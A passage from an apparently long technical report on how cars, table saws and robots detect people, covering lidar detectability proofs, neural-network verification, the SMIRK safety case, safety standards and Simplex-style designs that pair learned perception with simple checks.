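To follow these rules, a car must distinguish people from everything else along every path it could take. It must also judge whether other vehicles have people inside, because an empty parked car is only property. It doesn't need to tell a dog from a litter bin to give people priority, since both rank below people. That makes the rules easier to apply, though anyone who thinks a dog's interests matter in themselves will want the car to hit the bin instead.

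A car has good reason to recognise children, because they move less predictably than adults and may need a wider margin. But the ban on choosing by age means that the software can use the label "child" to forecast movement and must ignore it when choosing between unavoidable collisions. Engineers can arrange this if prediction and planning are separate, but it would be difficult even to check in a single network that runs from camera to steering.

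Uncertainty is a bigger problem for a simple rule that ranks people above property. Suppose a robotaxi with nobody inside must hit either an empty parked car or a small shape that its detector rates as 98% likely to be a bag and 2% likely to be a toddler. If no amount of property damage outweighs an injury to a person, the robotaxi must hit the parked car, even if the probability of a toddler were one in a million. Designers would need to choose a probability low enough to ignore, and the rule doesn't supply one. Whatever number they choose, the robotaxi needs strong evidence that something is not a person before treating it as expendable. A detector's failure to report a person isn't strong evidence, particularly for the children whom detectors miss most often.

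None of the pedestrian crashes reconstructed earlier depended on a choice between victims. Designers should probably give such choices much less weight than they give to forecasting ordinary movement, where labels affect what the car does every few seconds.

### After an impact

Before a collision, a car can treat a person and a cone alike by staying away from both. After a collision, it may be safest to pull out of traffic if the car has hit a cone, but if it has hit a person, moving at all may crush or drag them, as the Cruise car did in San Francisco.

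The car still does not need to classify the obstacle confidently if it follows the simple rule suggested earlier of staying put after hitting anything that might be a person. This rule has little downside if collisions are rare, although a car stopped in a fast lane is itself a danger.

### A saw that senses skin

A table saw can't avoid everything, because it has to cut wood. Steve Gass's saw, described in the first section, uses a hand-built detector to distinguish skin from wood by monitoring a small electrical signal on the blade. Oregon State University's *Table Saw Training* explains that the human body conducts electricity and has a fairly large capacitance, the ability to store electric charge. When skin touches the blade, the body absorbs part of the signal, and the drop triggers the brake. Dry wood absorbs too little to cause a drop.

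The detector reacts to the drop, whatever causes it. SawStop, the saw's maker, warns in its user manual that aluminium, carbon fibre and mirrored acrylic will typically set off the brake. Very wet wood and wet pressure-treated wood can also set it off. After a false alarm, the user has to replace the brake cartridge and perhaps the blade. The cartridge costs $69, according to the University of Texas' *Sawstop PCS31230-TGP252 Tablesaw*.

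To cut such materials, users can put the saw into bypass mode, which switches off the brake. SawStop says they can also make a test cut in this mode, and a flashing red light will warn them if the material is conductive. But the brake won't protect a hand that touches the blade in bypass mode. The detector's false positives therefore lead to false negatives, because people turn it off to cut materials it can't tell from skin.

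The US government considered requiring this kind of protection on all new table saws. The Federal Register's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) proposes limiting the cut to a depth of 3.5 millimetres when a probe standing in for a finger approaches the blade at 1 metre per second. At that speed, a finger travels 3.5 millimetres in 3.5 milliseconds, so a saw has almost no time to analyse what it has touched. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the rule would prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, with net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion.

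The proposal specified the required result but not the method of detection. It described a rival system from the Felder Group that creates an electric field around the blade and can detect an approaching hand before contact. The saw then reverses the polarity of two electromagnets so that they repel each other and push the blade below the table within milliseconds. Detecting the hand before contact gives the saw a little more time, but Felder offered the system only on its most expensive sliding table saw.

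The CPSC withdrew the proposal in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It later said that the rule would have mandated a single patented technology and created a monopoly, an objection to who would control the technology rather than to how well it detects hands. The proposal's wording didn't require SawStop's method, but the worry about a monopoly had some basis, since a US trade body had barred Bosch from importing a competing saw in 2017 because it infringed two SawStop patents.

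Designers can rely on one electrical measurement because it differs so much between skin and dry wood. The same detector would stop a butcher's saw at every cut, because that saw is meant to cut flesh. A robot mower has a similar difficulty telling a hedgehog from the wet grass around it.

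## What can be verified about each kind of detector?

A proof covers every case that meets its stated conditions, including cases nobody has recorded, while a test shows how a detector performed on one set of recordings. Bansal and colleagues proved what one part of Depth Clustering, the hand-built lidar algorithm described in the first section, can detect. No comparable proof exists for a full-sized neural network that detects pedestrians, so its developers have to argue from tests that it is safe enough. But the lidar proof is narrower than it first seems, and it concerns obstacles of a certain size, whether or not they are people.

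### How the algorithm separates road from obstacle

A rotating lidar has lasers stacked one above another, so each direction gives a vertical column of points. Depth Clustering works up the column from the lowest point, which it assumes is on the road. For each new point, it calculates the slope of the line from the point below:

$$\alpha=\arctan\left(\frac{\Delta z}{\Delta x}\right)$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the difference in height between the two points, and $\Delta x$ is the difference in their horizontal distance from the car. The slope is about 0 degrees along a flat road and 90 degrees up a wall. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one step to the next, the algorithm labels the new point and every point above it in the column as obstacles. It then groups the obstacle points into separate objects.

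Suppose a lidar is 2 metres above the road, its beams are 0.3 degrees apart, and a box stands 20 metres away. One beam hits the road half a metre in front of the box. The next beam up hits the box about 5 centimetres above the road. The slope between those points is only 6 degrees, so the algorithm still treats the upper one as road. If the box is at least 16 centimetres tall, a third beam hits it directly above the second, and the slope between those two points is 90 degrees. If the box is only 10 centimetres tall, the third beam passes over it and the algorithm misses it.

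### The detectability model

The same reasoning works for any lidar. Let $H_L$ be the lidar's height and $\xi_i$ the angle of beam $i$ below the horizontal. At distance $D$, that beam is at height

$$H_i(D)=H_L-D\tan\xi_i$$

Let $r$ be the lowest beam that hits the obstacle, so that beam $r-1$ lands on the road in front of it. For an upright obstacle of height $h$ on a flat road, Bansal and colleagues prove that the algorithm detects it in exactly two situations:

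- At least two beams hit it, which means that $h\ge H_{r+1}(D)$.
- Only beam $r$ hits it, and the slope up to that point is steep enough:

$$\arctan\left(\frac{H_r(D)}{D-H_L/\tan\xi_{r-1}}\right)>10^\circ$$

The proof for two beams adds up the changes in slope. The slope goes from 0 degrees on the road to some angle $\alpha$ at the lower point on the obstacle, then to 90 degrees at the upper point. These two changes, $\alpha$ and $90-\alpha$, total 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, far above the 10-degree threshold. With a single beam, the only change is from the road to the obstacle, and it must exceed 10 degrees by itself.

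This result is the core of the detectability model, which uses the lidar's height and beam angles to calculate the shortest obstacle that the algorithm is sure to detect at each distance. For the main lidar on Waymo's recording cars, that obstacle is less than half a metre tall at every distance up to 75 metres. Bansal and colleagues also extended the formulas to cover leaning obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground, changes in the slope of the road and small errors in measured distance.

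The model applies only under three conditions. Every beam that hits a solid surface must return a strong enough signal, which may not happen in fog or smoke, or on extremely absorbent, reflective or transparent surfaces. The obstacle must be too wide to fit between two neighbouring columns of points, which for Waymo's lidar means wider than about 18 centimetres at 75 metres. At least one beam must also land on the road in front of the obstacle. Waymo's lowest beam reaches the road 6.7 metres away, so the proof doesn't cover anything closer unless the car has extra lidars mounted lower down. The people in the Cruise and Zoox incidents were within that distance, on the ground right next to the car.

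### From obstacle height to a speed limit

*Perception Simplex* uses the model to calculate how fast a car may drive if it must always be able to stop for a stationary obstacle that the algorithm is sure to detect. A car at speed $v$ travels $vL$ during a delay of $L$ seconds and another $v^2/2a$ while braking at a rate of $a$. Setting the total equal to the available stopping distance $D_{stop}$ and solving for $v$ gives

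$$v=\sqrt{(aL)^2+2aD_{stop}}-aL$$

The worked example uses a simulated lidar with 32 beams, half as many as Waymo's, and a 0.75-metre-high obstacle representing the back of a car. With this lidar and obstacle, the car has about 21.1 metres to stop, after subtracting a 10-centimetre safety margin. If it starts braking after 0.01 seconds and slows at 7.5 metres per second squared, the safe speed is 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. In simulations that started below this speed, a car whose learned software had stopped detecting the obstacle did as well as one that braked from the first moment.

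The formula makes it easy to check how much the limit depends on each assumption. Each row of the table changes one assumption in the published example.

| Assumption | Safe speed |
|---|---|
| Published example | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| Delay of 0.048 seconds | 17.4 m/s (63 km/h) |
| Delay of 0.5 seconds | 14.4 m/s (52 km/h) |
| Braking at 4 m/s², as on a slippery road | 13.0 m/s (47 km/h) |
| Obstacle 0.3 metres high | 11.7 m/s (42 km/h) |

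The formula requires the longest possible delay, but 0.01 seconds is closer to the average computing time in the *Perception Simplex* tests, where the longest times add up to 0.048 seconds. Using 0.048 seconds hardly changes the result. Real brakes also take time to build up force, and an extra half-second for that would change the result more.

A person lying on the road is roughly 0.3 metres high. By the same geometry, the simulated lidar is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of that height only within about 9.4 metres. So the published limit of 64 km/h doesn't protect someone lying down, though designers could protect them by choosing a lower speed or a lidar with more beams. *Perception Simplex* describes a hypothetical regulation requiring all vehicles and structures to be taller than the minimum detectable height, which couldn't be applied to people.

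The limit may not protect even a standing adult. The simulated lidar records one column of points per degree, so at 21 metres an obstacle must be 37 centimetres wide to guarantee that at least one point lands on it. The back of a car is much wider than that, but a slim pedestrian seen from the side may be narrower. With Waymo's finer lidar, 5 centimetres would be enough at that distance.

### The test on Waymo's recordings

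Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes chosen at random from Waymo's public recordings. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and other obstacles, counting each one again in every scan. Of these, 93,030 were far enough away for the proof to apply, and 7,565 of those were on a possible collision course with the car.

A program counted an obstacle as detected if the algorithm's boxes covered at least 75% of the side facing the car, at about the right distance. The program counted 7,402 obstacles as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163, about 2%, by hand and judged that none was a real miss. In 153 cases, the label's box was larger than the obstacle or offset from it. In one of these, the algorithm had covered 73.5% of an oversized box. The other 10 cases were all the same vehicle in consecutive scans, which the algorithm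 had split into two boxes.

These explanations are plausible, since Zhang and colleagues also found wrong labels in the Caltech benchmark. But the researchers were judging their own test, and they inspected only the apparent failures. Wrong labels may also have hidden some real misses among the 7,402 matches. The check would have been more convincing if independent inspectors had reviewed a mixture of matched and unmatched cases without knowing which was which.

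The 7,565 cases are also far from independent. A car that stays ahead for a few seconds appears in dozens of scans, and an algorithm that detects it in one will usually detect it in the next. Zero misses in 7,565 independent cases would suggest a true miss rate below about 0.04%, but if the cases came from 200 separate obstacles that the algorithm either always or never detected, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. Bansal and colleagues don't report the number of separate obstacles, or how many of the 7,565 cases were pedestrians.

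The test also doesn't penalize false positives. It accepts detections closer than the real obstacle, so an algorithm that reported a wall right in front of the car in every scan would have scored perfectly.

### What the proof leaves out

The speed limit covers obstacles that are standing still or moving away. Allowing for a person who walks straight towards the car at 1.3 metres per second lowers the limit only slightly, to about 16.5 metres per second. People at the kerb, who may step out, are harder to allow for, as the previous section explained.

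The proof also ends once the algorithm has separated obstacle points from road. The complete algorithm, which *Perception Simplex* relies on, then groups the points and filters out noise. In principle, the filter could discard the few points on a small child after the proven step had labelled them correctly. Designers could close this gap in the proof by removing the later steps, but the detector would then be less usable, because those steps reduce false positives and the model puts no limit on how many occur.

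Weather causes a different problem, because it can break the constraint that every beam returns a signal. *Perception Simplex* offers a rule of thumb for this. A beam that travels a distance $R$ keeps a share $e^{-\sigma R}$ of its power, where $\sigma$ is larger in murkier air. If the lidar always needs the same minimum share, its range must shrink as $\sigma$ grows:

$$R_{now}=\frac{\sigma_{clear}}{\sigma_{now}}\,R_{clear}$$

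Typical values of $\sigma$ are 0.1 in clear air, 1 in haze and 10 in fog, so a range of 100 metres in clear air falls to 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in fog. The lowest beam of the simulated lidar meets the road 3.9 metres away, so in fog the lidar would not detect the road and the detectability model would not apply.

This rule is probably much too pessimistic. It leaves out the spreading of reflected light, which weakens the signal with the square of the distance and is the main limit on range in clear air. If $\sigma$ is measured per kilometre, as is usual, and the returning power is proportional to $e^{-2\sigma R}/R^2$, the same fog cuts the range from 100 metres to about 57. This calculation still leaves out light that bounces off the droplets and registers as false obstacles. A car needs a good estimate of its lidar's current range to set a safe speed, and *Perception Simplex* leaves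 that estimate to future work.

### Why networks are harder to verify

Proving that a detector works requires defining what it should detect. For Depth Clustering, an obstacle is a surface of a certain height at a certain distance, and geometry determines where the beams hit it. A camera network receives a grid of pixel values, and nobody has a formula for which grids contain a pedestrian; such a formula would itself be a perfect hand-built detector.

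Researchers therefore usually prove a weaker property called local robustness. They take one image that the network handles correctly and try to show that no small change to it, such as making each pixel slightly lighter or darker, would change the answer. The proof covers only small changes to that one image, so the network could still miss a pedestrian in a different coat or half a metre to the left.

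Even this is hard to compute. Suppose a network's score is $a-b+0.1$, where $a$ and $b$ both equal the brightness $x$ of one pixel, between 0 and 1. The score is always 0.1. But a simple checker that tracks only the possible range of each number computes a range of −0.9 to 1.1 for the score, so it can't prove that the score is positive. It can prove this if it splits the range of $x$ into 11 equal parts and checks each one separately. With two such pixels it might need 121 parts, and with three 1,331. Better tools also track how the numbers depend on each other, so they need far fewer splits. But verifying even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

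In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) show how far neural network verification has come. The competition includes an object detector based on the well-known YOLOv2 network, but with most of that network replaced by a much smaller one. Its images are 52 pixels square, so a pedestrian of the minimum height in the usual benchmarks would fill one from top to bottom. The tools try to prove that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the object after any small change to the image. In another task, they try to prove that a robot's network for recognising indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

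Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. For one of the competition's tasks, a researcher trained image classifiers to make proofs possible. One classifier, built to withstand changes of 8 brightness levels out of 255, classified 57% of ordinary test images correctly. The best tool could prove that it would withstand such changes on only 35% of the test images. Across six classifiers of this kind, the tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 proofs, even with more than 16 minutes for each.

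The checkers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer, and one gave 955 such answers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. While building it, the researchers found errors that undermined the guarantees of earlier checkers. Good tools are becoming easier to build, though. An AI system wrote the code for Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, from its author's instructions, and Vibecheck gave no incorrect answers.

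*LipSSD* (2026) concludes, though, that formal verification does not yet work for detectors of realistic size. It describes an alternative called median smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and takes the median of the resulting boxes. This gives guarantees about both the boxes and their labels, but again only for small changes to one image. LipSSD's own method limits how sharply parts of a network can react to changes in their input. It is meant to make the detector more robust in tests but comes with no guarantee.

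Some neural networks can be verified, so Bansal and colleagues go too far in calling networks "inherently unverifiable". One of the competition's oldest tasks involves 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 artificial neurons and only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. Because these inputs are physical quantities, engineers can state rules about whole regions of the sky, and tools can prove that the networks follow many of them. A small learned detector that worked from a few lidar measurements might be verifiable in the same way. Dalal and Triggs's detector is partly hand-built, but nobody can define its correct output, a problem networks can also have. Proofs depend on having a few meaningful inputs and a precise goal. Short hand-written rules are easier to verify because they usually have both.

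### A safety case for a learned detector

Developers who can't prove that a detector works can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). It covers the learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 pieces of evidence, including requirements for the training images and a log of the system's errors.

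SMIRK's radar first looks for any object the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly filter, rejects the image if it looks too different from the training images. A few hand-written rules make a final check, for example that the pedestrian isn't in midair. If the object passes every stage, the car brakes. The filter and the rules can prevent braking but can't start it.

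The safety case applies only when the car is driving at up to 70 km/h on a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. Borg and colleagues explicitly exclude people sitting or lying on the road.

Within those conditions, they set numerical limits, and engineers from a different company checked them on 208,884 simulated images that the developers had not used.

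| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per 100 images within 80 metres | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone had too many false positives. The filter cut them by more than 90%, but it made SMIRK miss about 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. Across all distances it added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were of one figure, a man dressed as a construction worker. The training images contained people in casual and business clothes but no construction workers, so the filter probably treated him as an anomaly. SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once the filter has rejected it, so a single error could make it ignore a worker for the rest of the car's approach. The safety case still passes because the miss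 rate of 3.2% is below the 7% limit for pedestrians as a whole.

The last row of the table has two limits because Borg and colleagues use different ones in their requirements and their results. They require 99% of five-image runs to have no more than one miss, but report results against a limit that amounts to 97%. SMIRK meets the 97% limit but not the 99% one. Readers can find such problems because the team published the whole safety case, the software and the data. Outsiders can rarely check a carmaker's safety case this way.

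Borg and colleagues also tested the complete SMIRK system in 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, chosen so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. It braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. Even instant braking at 7.5 metres per second squared would have needed about 23 metres, so a better detector would not have helped.

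All of this evidence comes from a simulator. It includes only eight human figures, and the objects that SMIRK must not brake for are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. Borg and colleagues say that such simple objects particularly limit what the tests show about false positives. Real streets have objects that look more like people, such as posters, statues and coats on hooks. Earlier sections also described networks that miss a fifth or more of the people in real photographs. The case therefore shows how to organise an argument for a learned detector, but it isn't evidence that one is safe on a road.

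A safety case can also combine tests with a proof. For example, a detectability model could support the claim that a car will stop for large stationary obstacles, and test results could support the claims about people.

### What standards and regulations require

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. The standard then recommends design and testing methods, more strongly for more serious hazards, but developers can use other methods if they justify them.

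A detector can also be dangerous when nothing has broken. In Tempe, Uber's software followed its design when it discarded the woman's earlier positions. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, including those caused by the limits of machine learning. Developers must identify situations that could make the system behave dangerously, test the known ones, search for unknown ones and change the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. Borg and colleagues point out that each organisation still decides how to gather evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

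SMIRK's hazard analysis shows how much room this leaves for judgment. The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe than needless braking, but also as easier to control, because the driver can still brake. A driverless car has no driver to do that, so the same detector with the same error rate would need a much stronger safety case.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to systems that contain AI. It calls for an argument, with evidence, that the AI part is safe enough, and it covers the data as well as the trained model. It doesn't require a formal proof or a hand-built backup.

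The US pedestrian-braking rule, which NHTSA issued in 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, tests the finished car instead of the development process. New cars and light trucks must brake automatically to avoid pedestrian dummies on a test track, in daylight and in the dark. A carmaker can meet that requirement with written rules, a neural network or both. Passing shows only that the car avoided those dummies under those conditions, and the IIHS tests showed that a change of clothes can greatly affect the result.

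## How are fixed rules combined with learned perception?

Designers who can't verify a neural network can still limit what it can do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach while full verification isn't feasible. It builds on Simplex, a design that Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. In Simplex, a complex program controls the system only while a simple, trusted program could still take over safely.

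### A simple program behind a complex one

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Bubble sort is slow but short enough to prove correct, while a faster, more complicated program may contain bugs. Sha lets the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, change or delete items, and then runs a short check that the result is in order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

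A steering command has no such quick test of correctness. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the system carried out the command, and rejects the command if recovery might fail. It has to switch to the simple controller early enough for that controller to work. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, compares switching at the very edge of safety to stopping a car just before it hits a wall.

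Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its main flight software is new and complex, but a second controller uses the 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The main software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle. Course slides from the University of Illinois use power steering as a more everyday example. The motor makes steering easy, and a mechanical link keeps the car steerable if the power fails.

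A second complex program would help less than a simple one. In Sha's model, the chance $R$ that a program runs for a time $t$ without failing depends on its complexity $C$ and the effort $E$ spent on developing it:

$$R=e^{-kCt/E}$$

Suppose $kt=1$, $C=1$ and the budget is 10 units of effort. A single program that gets the whole budget works 90.5% of the time. If three teams share the budget and their programs vote, each program works only 74.1% of the time, and the majority is right 83.3% of the time. If the budget is instead split evenly between a complex program and a backup one-tenth as complex, the complex program works 81.9% of the time and the backup 98.0%. If the system always switches to the backup when it should, both fail only 0.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% for two equally complex programs.

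These figures assume that the programs fail independently. According to Foo's slides, no method can ensure this, and US aviation guidance discourages the voting scheme partly for that reason. The switching rule is also hard to get right, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design a new one for each use.

### The decision to brake

*Perception Simplex*, which Sha co-wrote, applies the idea to obstacle detection. The complex part is Apollo 5.0, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and the simple part is Depth Clustering, the hand-built lidar algorithm. Each produces a list of obstacles. Whenever either list changes, a short program goes through the lidar obstacles one by one:

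1. If Apollo's detections cover the obstacle, move on to the next one.
2. If they don't, work out whether the obstacle and the car could occupy the same ground before the car could stop. If they couldn't, move on.
3. If they could, brake.

Suppose the lidar algorithm finds a parked van, a litter bin on the pavement and a woman crossing the road, and Apollo has found only the van. The program skips the van because Apollo has already detected it, skips the bin because the car will not go near it, and brakes for the woman. It releases the brakes once Apollo detects her, as with the deer in an earlier section. The program can add an obstacle that Apollo missed but never deletes one that Apollo found.

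The lidar layer has a narrower job than the backup controller in Sha's original design. It can't drive the car, only limit its speed and brake for obstacles that the learned perception missed. *Perception Simplex* justifies this focus on missed obstacles with four fatal crashes that have public investigation reports. In three of them, the car had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash barrier. The fourth, in Tempe, was the only one that killed a pedestrian, and the software had detected her. The published crashes therefore support the design better for large objects than for people.

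### What happened in 2,400 simulated runs

In each run, a car drove towards a stationary vehicle in its path, which it was supposed to pass. The researchers tested three set-ups at eight starting speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second and ten distances from 10 to 100 metres. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 2,400 runs. In the first set-up, Apollo drove alone. In the second, the car braked fully from the start, which gave the best result braking could achieve. In the third, the researchers deleted the vehicle from Apollo's list of obstacles, so only the lidar layer could respond to it.

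Three of the starting speeds (5, 10 and 15 metres per second) were below the calculated safe speed of 17.71. In these runs, the lidar layer had the same outcomes as braking from the start. Those outcomes could still include crashes. At 15 metres per second and the assumed braking rate, a car needs 15 metres to stop, so it can't avoid a vehicle that is 10 metres away when the run begins.

Above the safe speed, a car with the lidar layer collided more often than one that braked from the start, because the layer sometimes detected the obstacle too late. The car still stopped safely in some runs, partly because lidar beams happened to hit the obstacle from further away than the guarantee requires. At long distances, Apollo also sometimes slowed the car independently. False positives helped too, since a car that had already braked for one had more time to stop for the real obstacle. The researchers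 excluded the 0.3% of runs in which a very fast car went out of control and left the road.

There is much less evidence on unnecessary braking. *Perception Simplex* shows one comparison, in which a car starts at 1 metre per second with an obstacle 50 metres ahead in the next lane and no deliberately introduced faults. The lidar layer caused some extra braking, most noticeably about two seconds in, when it had detected the obstacle and Apollo had not. Such mismatches are likely because Apollo's detection steps took about 70 milliseconds on average, while the lidar layer took about 8. A comparison that starts below walking pace on a nearly empty road is weak evidence of how often a car would brake unnecessarily in a city.

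### Letting the check use learned information

*Perception Simplex* has no information about lanes, so it can stop the car for a van parked safely in the next lane if the learned software misses the van. In *Synergistic Simplex*, published in May 2026, Bansal and colleagues let the lidar layer use the learned software's estimate of the lanes. The car still brakes for a missed obstacle in its own lane, but it only eases off the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane. The lidar layer ignores obstacles further to the side.

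Information also goes the other way. Instead of braking at once, the lidar layer can send the obstacle's position to the learned planner so that the planner can produce a new path. The lidar layer then checks that path and brakes only if it is unsafe too. This part is fairly easy to justify because the car follows either a path that has passed the check or the lidar layer's own braking manoeuvre. The proof holds only if every path that passes really is safe and the car starts in a state from which it can always brake safely.

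Using unverified lane estimates requires more care, and Bansal and colleagues note that certification standards prohibit it. They represent the software as a diagram in which arrows run from each function to the functions that depend on it. The lidar layer may use a learned function only if no path of arrows connects that function to the learned obstacle detector in either direction. This rule excludes functions that the detector depends on, because a single fault there could mislead both layers, and functions that depend on the detector, because they would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover.

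If only the learned obstacle detector fails, the guarantee is as strong as before. If lane detection fails as well, neither design guarantees safety, but the risks differ. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane fault by itself makes the car's plan unsafe, $f_2$ the chance that a missed obstacle does so, and $f_3$ the chance that a lane fault misleads the lidar layer. When both lane and obstacle detection have failed, the chance of an unsafe plan is

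$$\begin{aligned}\text{learned software alone:}&\quad f_1+f_2-f_1f_2\\ \text{Perception Simplex:}&\quad f_1\\ \text{Synergistic Simplex:}&\quad f_1+f_2f_3-f_1f_2f_3\end{aligned}$$

With invented values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, these come to 90%, 50% and 70%. The new design gives up half the protection that the lidar layer provided in this situation. Bansal and colleagues accept this because a car that can't find its lane is dangerous anyway.

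How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together, which the diagram doesn't show. Two functions with no arrow between them can still share a camera, and low sun could hide the lane markings and a pedestrian at once. In the tests, both outputs came from a single driving network, TransFuser++, which probably makes shared faults more likely. The lane rule also suits parked cars better than people, because the guarantee covers only stationary obstacles. A pedestrian in the next lane may be about to walk into the car's lane, as the woman in Tempe was.

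In the main tests, a stationary obstacle that the learned software had missed was either in the car's lane or close to it in the next lane. Each system had ten runs in each situation.

| System | Collisions, own lane | Trips finished, own lane | Trips finished, next lane | Average time, next lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| *Perception Simplex* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
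| *Synergistic Simplex* | 0 | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

The rise from one finished trip to seven is probably not due to chance, but ten runs are too few to measure its size precisely. A run ended as soon as the car stopped completely, so one needless stop counted as a complete failure, even though on a real road the car could have set off again.

Bansal and colleagues tested replanning separately, in a different simulator, because TransFuser++ can't accept outside constraints. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its own lane. They give no result for the same planner without replanning, so the gain is unclear. No test combined replanning with the use of lane information.

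### Written rules that depend on a learned detector

In these designs, a hand-built detector checks a learned one. Engineers can also let a network find the person and write down what the machine must do next. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, built a factory robot controller this way. A neural network finds people in camera images, and the software calculates their distance $d$ from the robot. The robot may work normally only if

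$$d \ge v_{max}T_{stop}+1.5\,d_{brake}$$

where $v_{max}$ is the highest speed at which person and robot could approach each other, $T_{stop}$ is the delay from camera to command, and $d_{brake}$ is the robot's braking distance. A language model helped derive this rule from a safety standard during design, subject to engineers' checks, but plays no part while the robot is running.

The longest delay in 10,000 cycles was 58 milliseconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 9 centimetres. The timing is therefore predictable, but the network can still miss a worker, and then the rule can't respond. Huang and colleagues measure delays and recovery from hardware faults but report no miss rate for people.

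A written rule can also account for a network's uncertainty about what it has detected. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) gives the example of a person pushing a bicycle, to whom a network assigns the labels "cyclist" (55%), "pedestrian" (40%) and "car" (5%). The most likely label is wrong. The paper's rule collects the most likely labels until their total reaches a chosen level, such as 95%, and requires an action that is safe for all of them. In this example, the vehicle must act in a way that is safe for both a cyclist and a pedestrian.

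The rule works only if the percentages are accurate, so that labels given 40% are right 40% of the time. A level of 95% would also allow one wrong set in 20, which is far too many for a car. At 99.99%, the set might include nearly every class, and the car would have to prepare for the most unpredictable movement of any of them. Salay and Czarnecki add that there may be no single action that is safe for every label in the set. Even so, this is a sensible way to use an unsteady classifier. In Tempe, it might have stopped the software from relying on "vehicle" or "bicycle" alone, though it would have helped most if "pedestrian" had been among the likely labels.

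### What Waymo and NVIDIA disclose

Waymo has moved away from separate networks for separate tasks, such as detecting pedestrians, because they became impossible to maintain at scale. But it still doesn't let one network drive unchecked. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says this is because even the best AI models still hallucinate and a car can't hit refresh.

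At Waymo, a separate AI layer checks each path that the driving model proposes. The physical limits and traffic laws it applies are fixed, but the rest of the layer may not be, because Waymo says it also uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. According to Waymo's 2025 account, the foundation model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. If those signals include the positions of pedestrians, the check could also miss anyone the model misses. Waymo does not say whether the layer has its own detector, which limits it enforces or how often it rejects a path.

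NVIDIA, which sells chips and driving software to carmakers, puts more emphasis on written rules. In a June 2026 blog post, it describes a layer of "deterministic, rule-based functions" that surrounds AI driving models such as its own, Alpamayo. The layer includes automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. The operating system below it isolates safety-critical functions so that faults elsewhere can't reach the controls, and schedules tasks so that they run on time. Sha asks for both in a Simplex system, since a backup is useless if the complex program can corrupt or delay it.

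NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* likewise says the company pairs Alpamayo with independent safety checks. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" and classical driving tools alongside it. None of these accounts explains which takes precedence when the checks and the AI model disagree, or whether the emergency brake recognises pedestrians by rules or with a trained network. A braking rule may be fully deterministic even if it relies on a learned detector. In a separate safety report, NVIDIA says that failures to detect a pedestrian in the car's path must be "sufficiently rare", but gives no number.

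Both companies, then, put fixed limits around a learned driver. Neither has said that it uses a hand-built detector for people.

### Two detectors joined by "or"

A car with two detectors can brake if either detects a person. This reduces misses most when the detectors miss different people.

Suppose a learned detector misses 2% of the pedestrians a car encounters and a hand-built one misses 10%. If they fail independently, the hand-built detector also misses 10% of the people whom the learned one misses, so the share missed by both is

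$$0.02\times0.10=0.002$$

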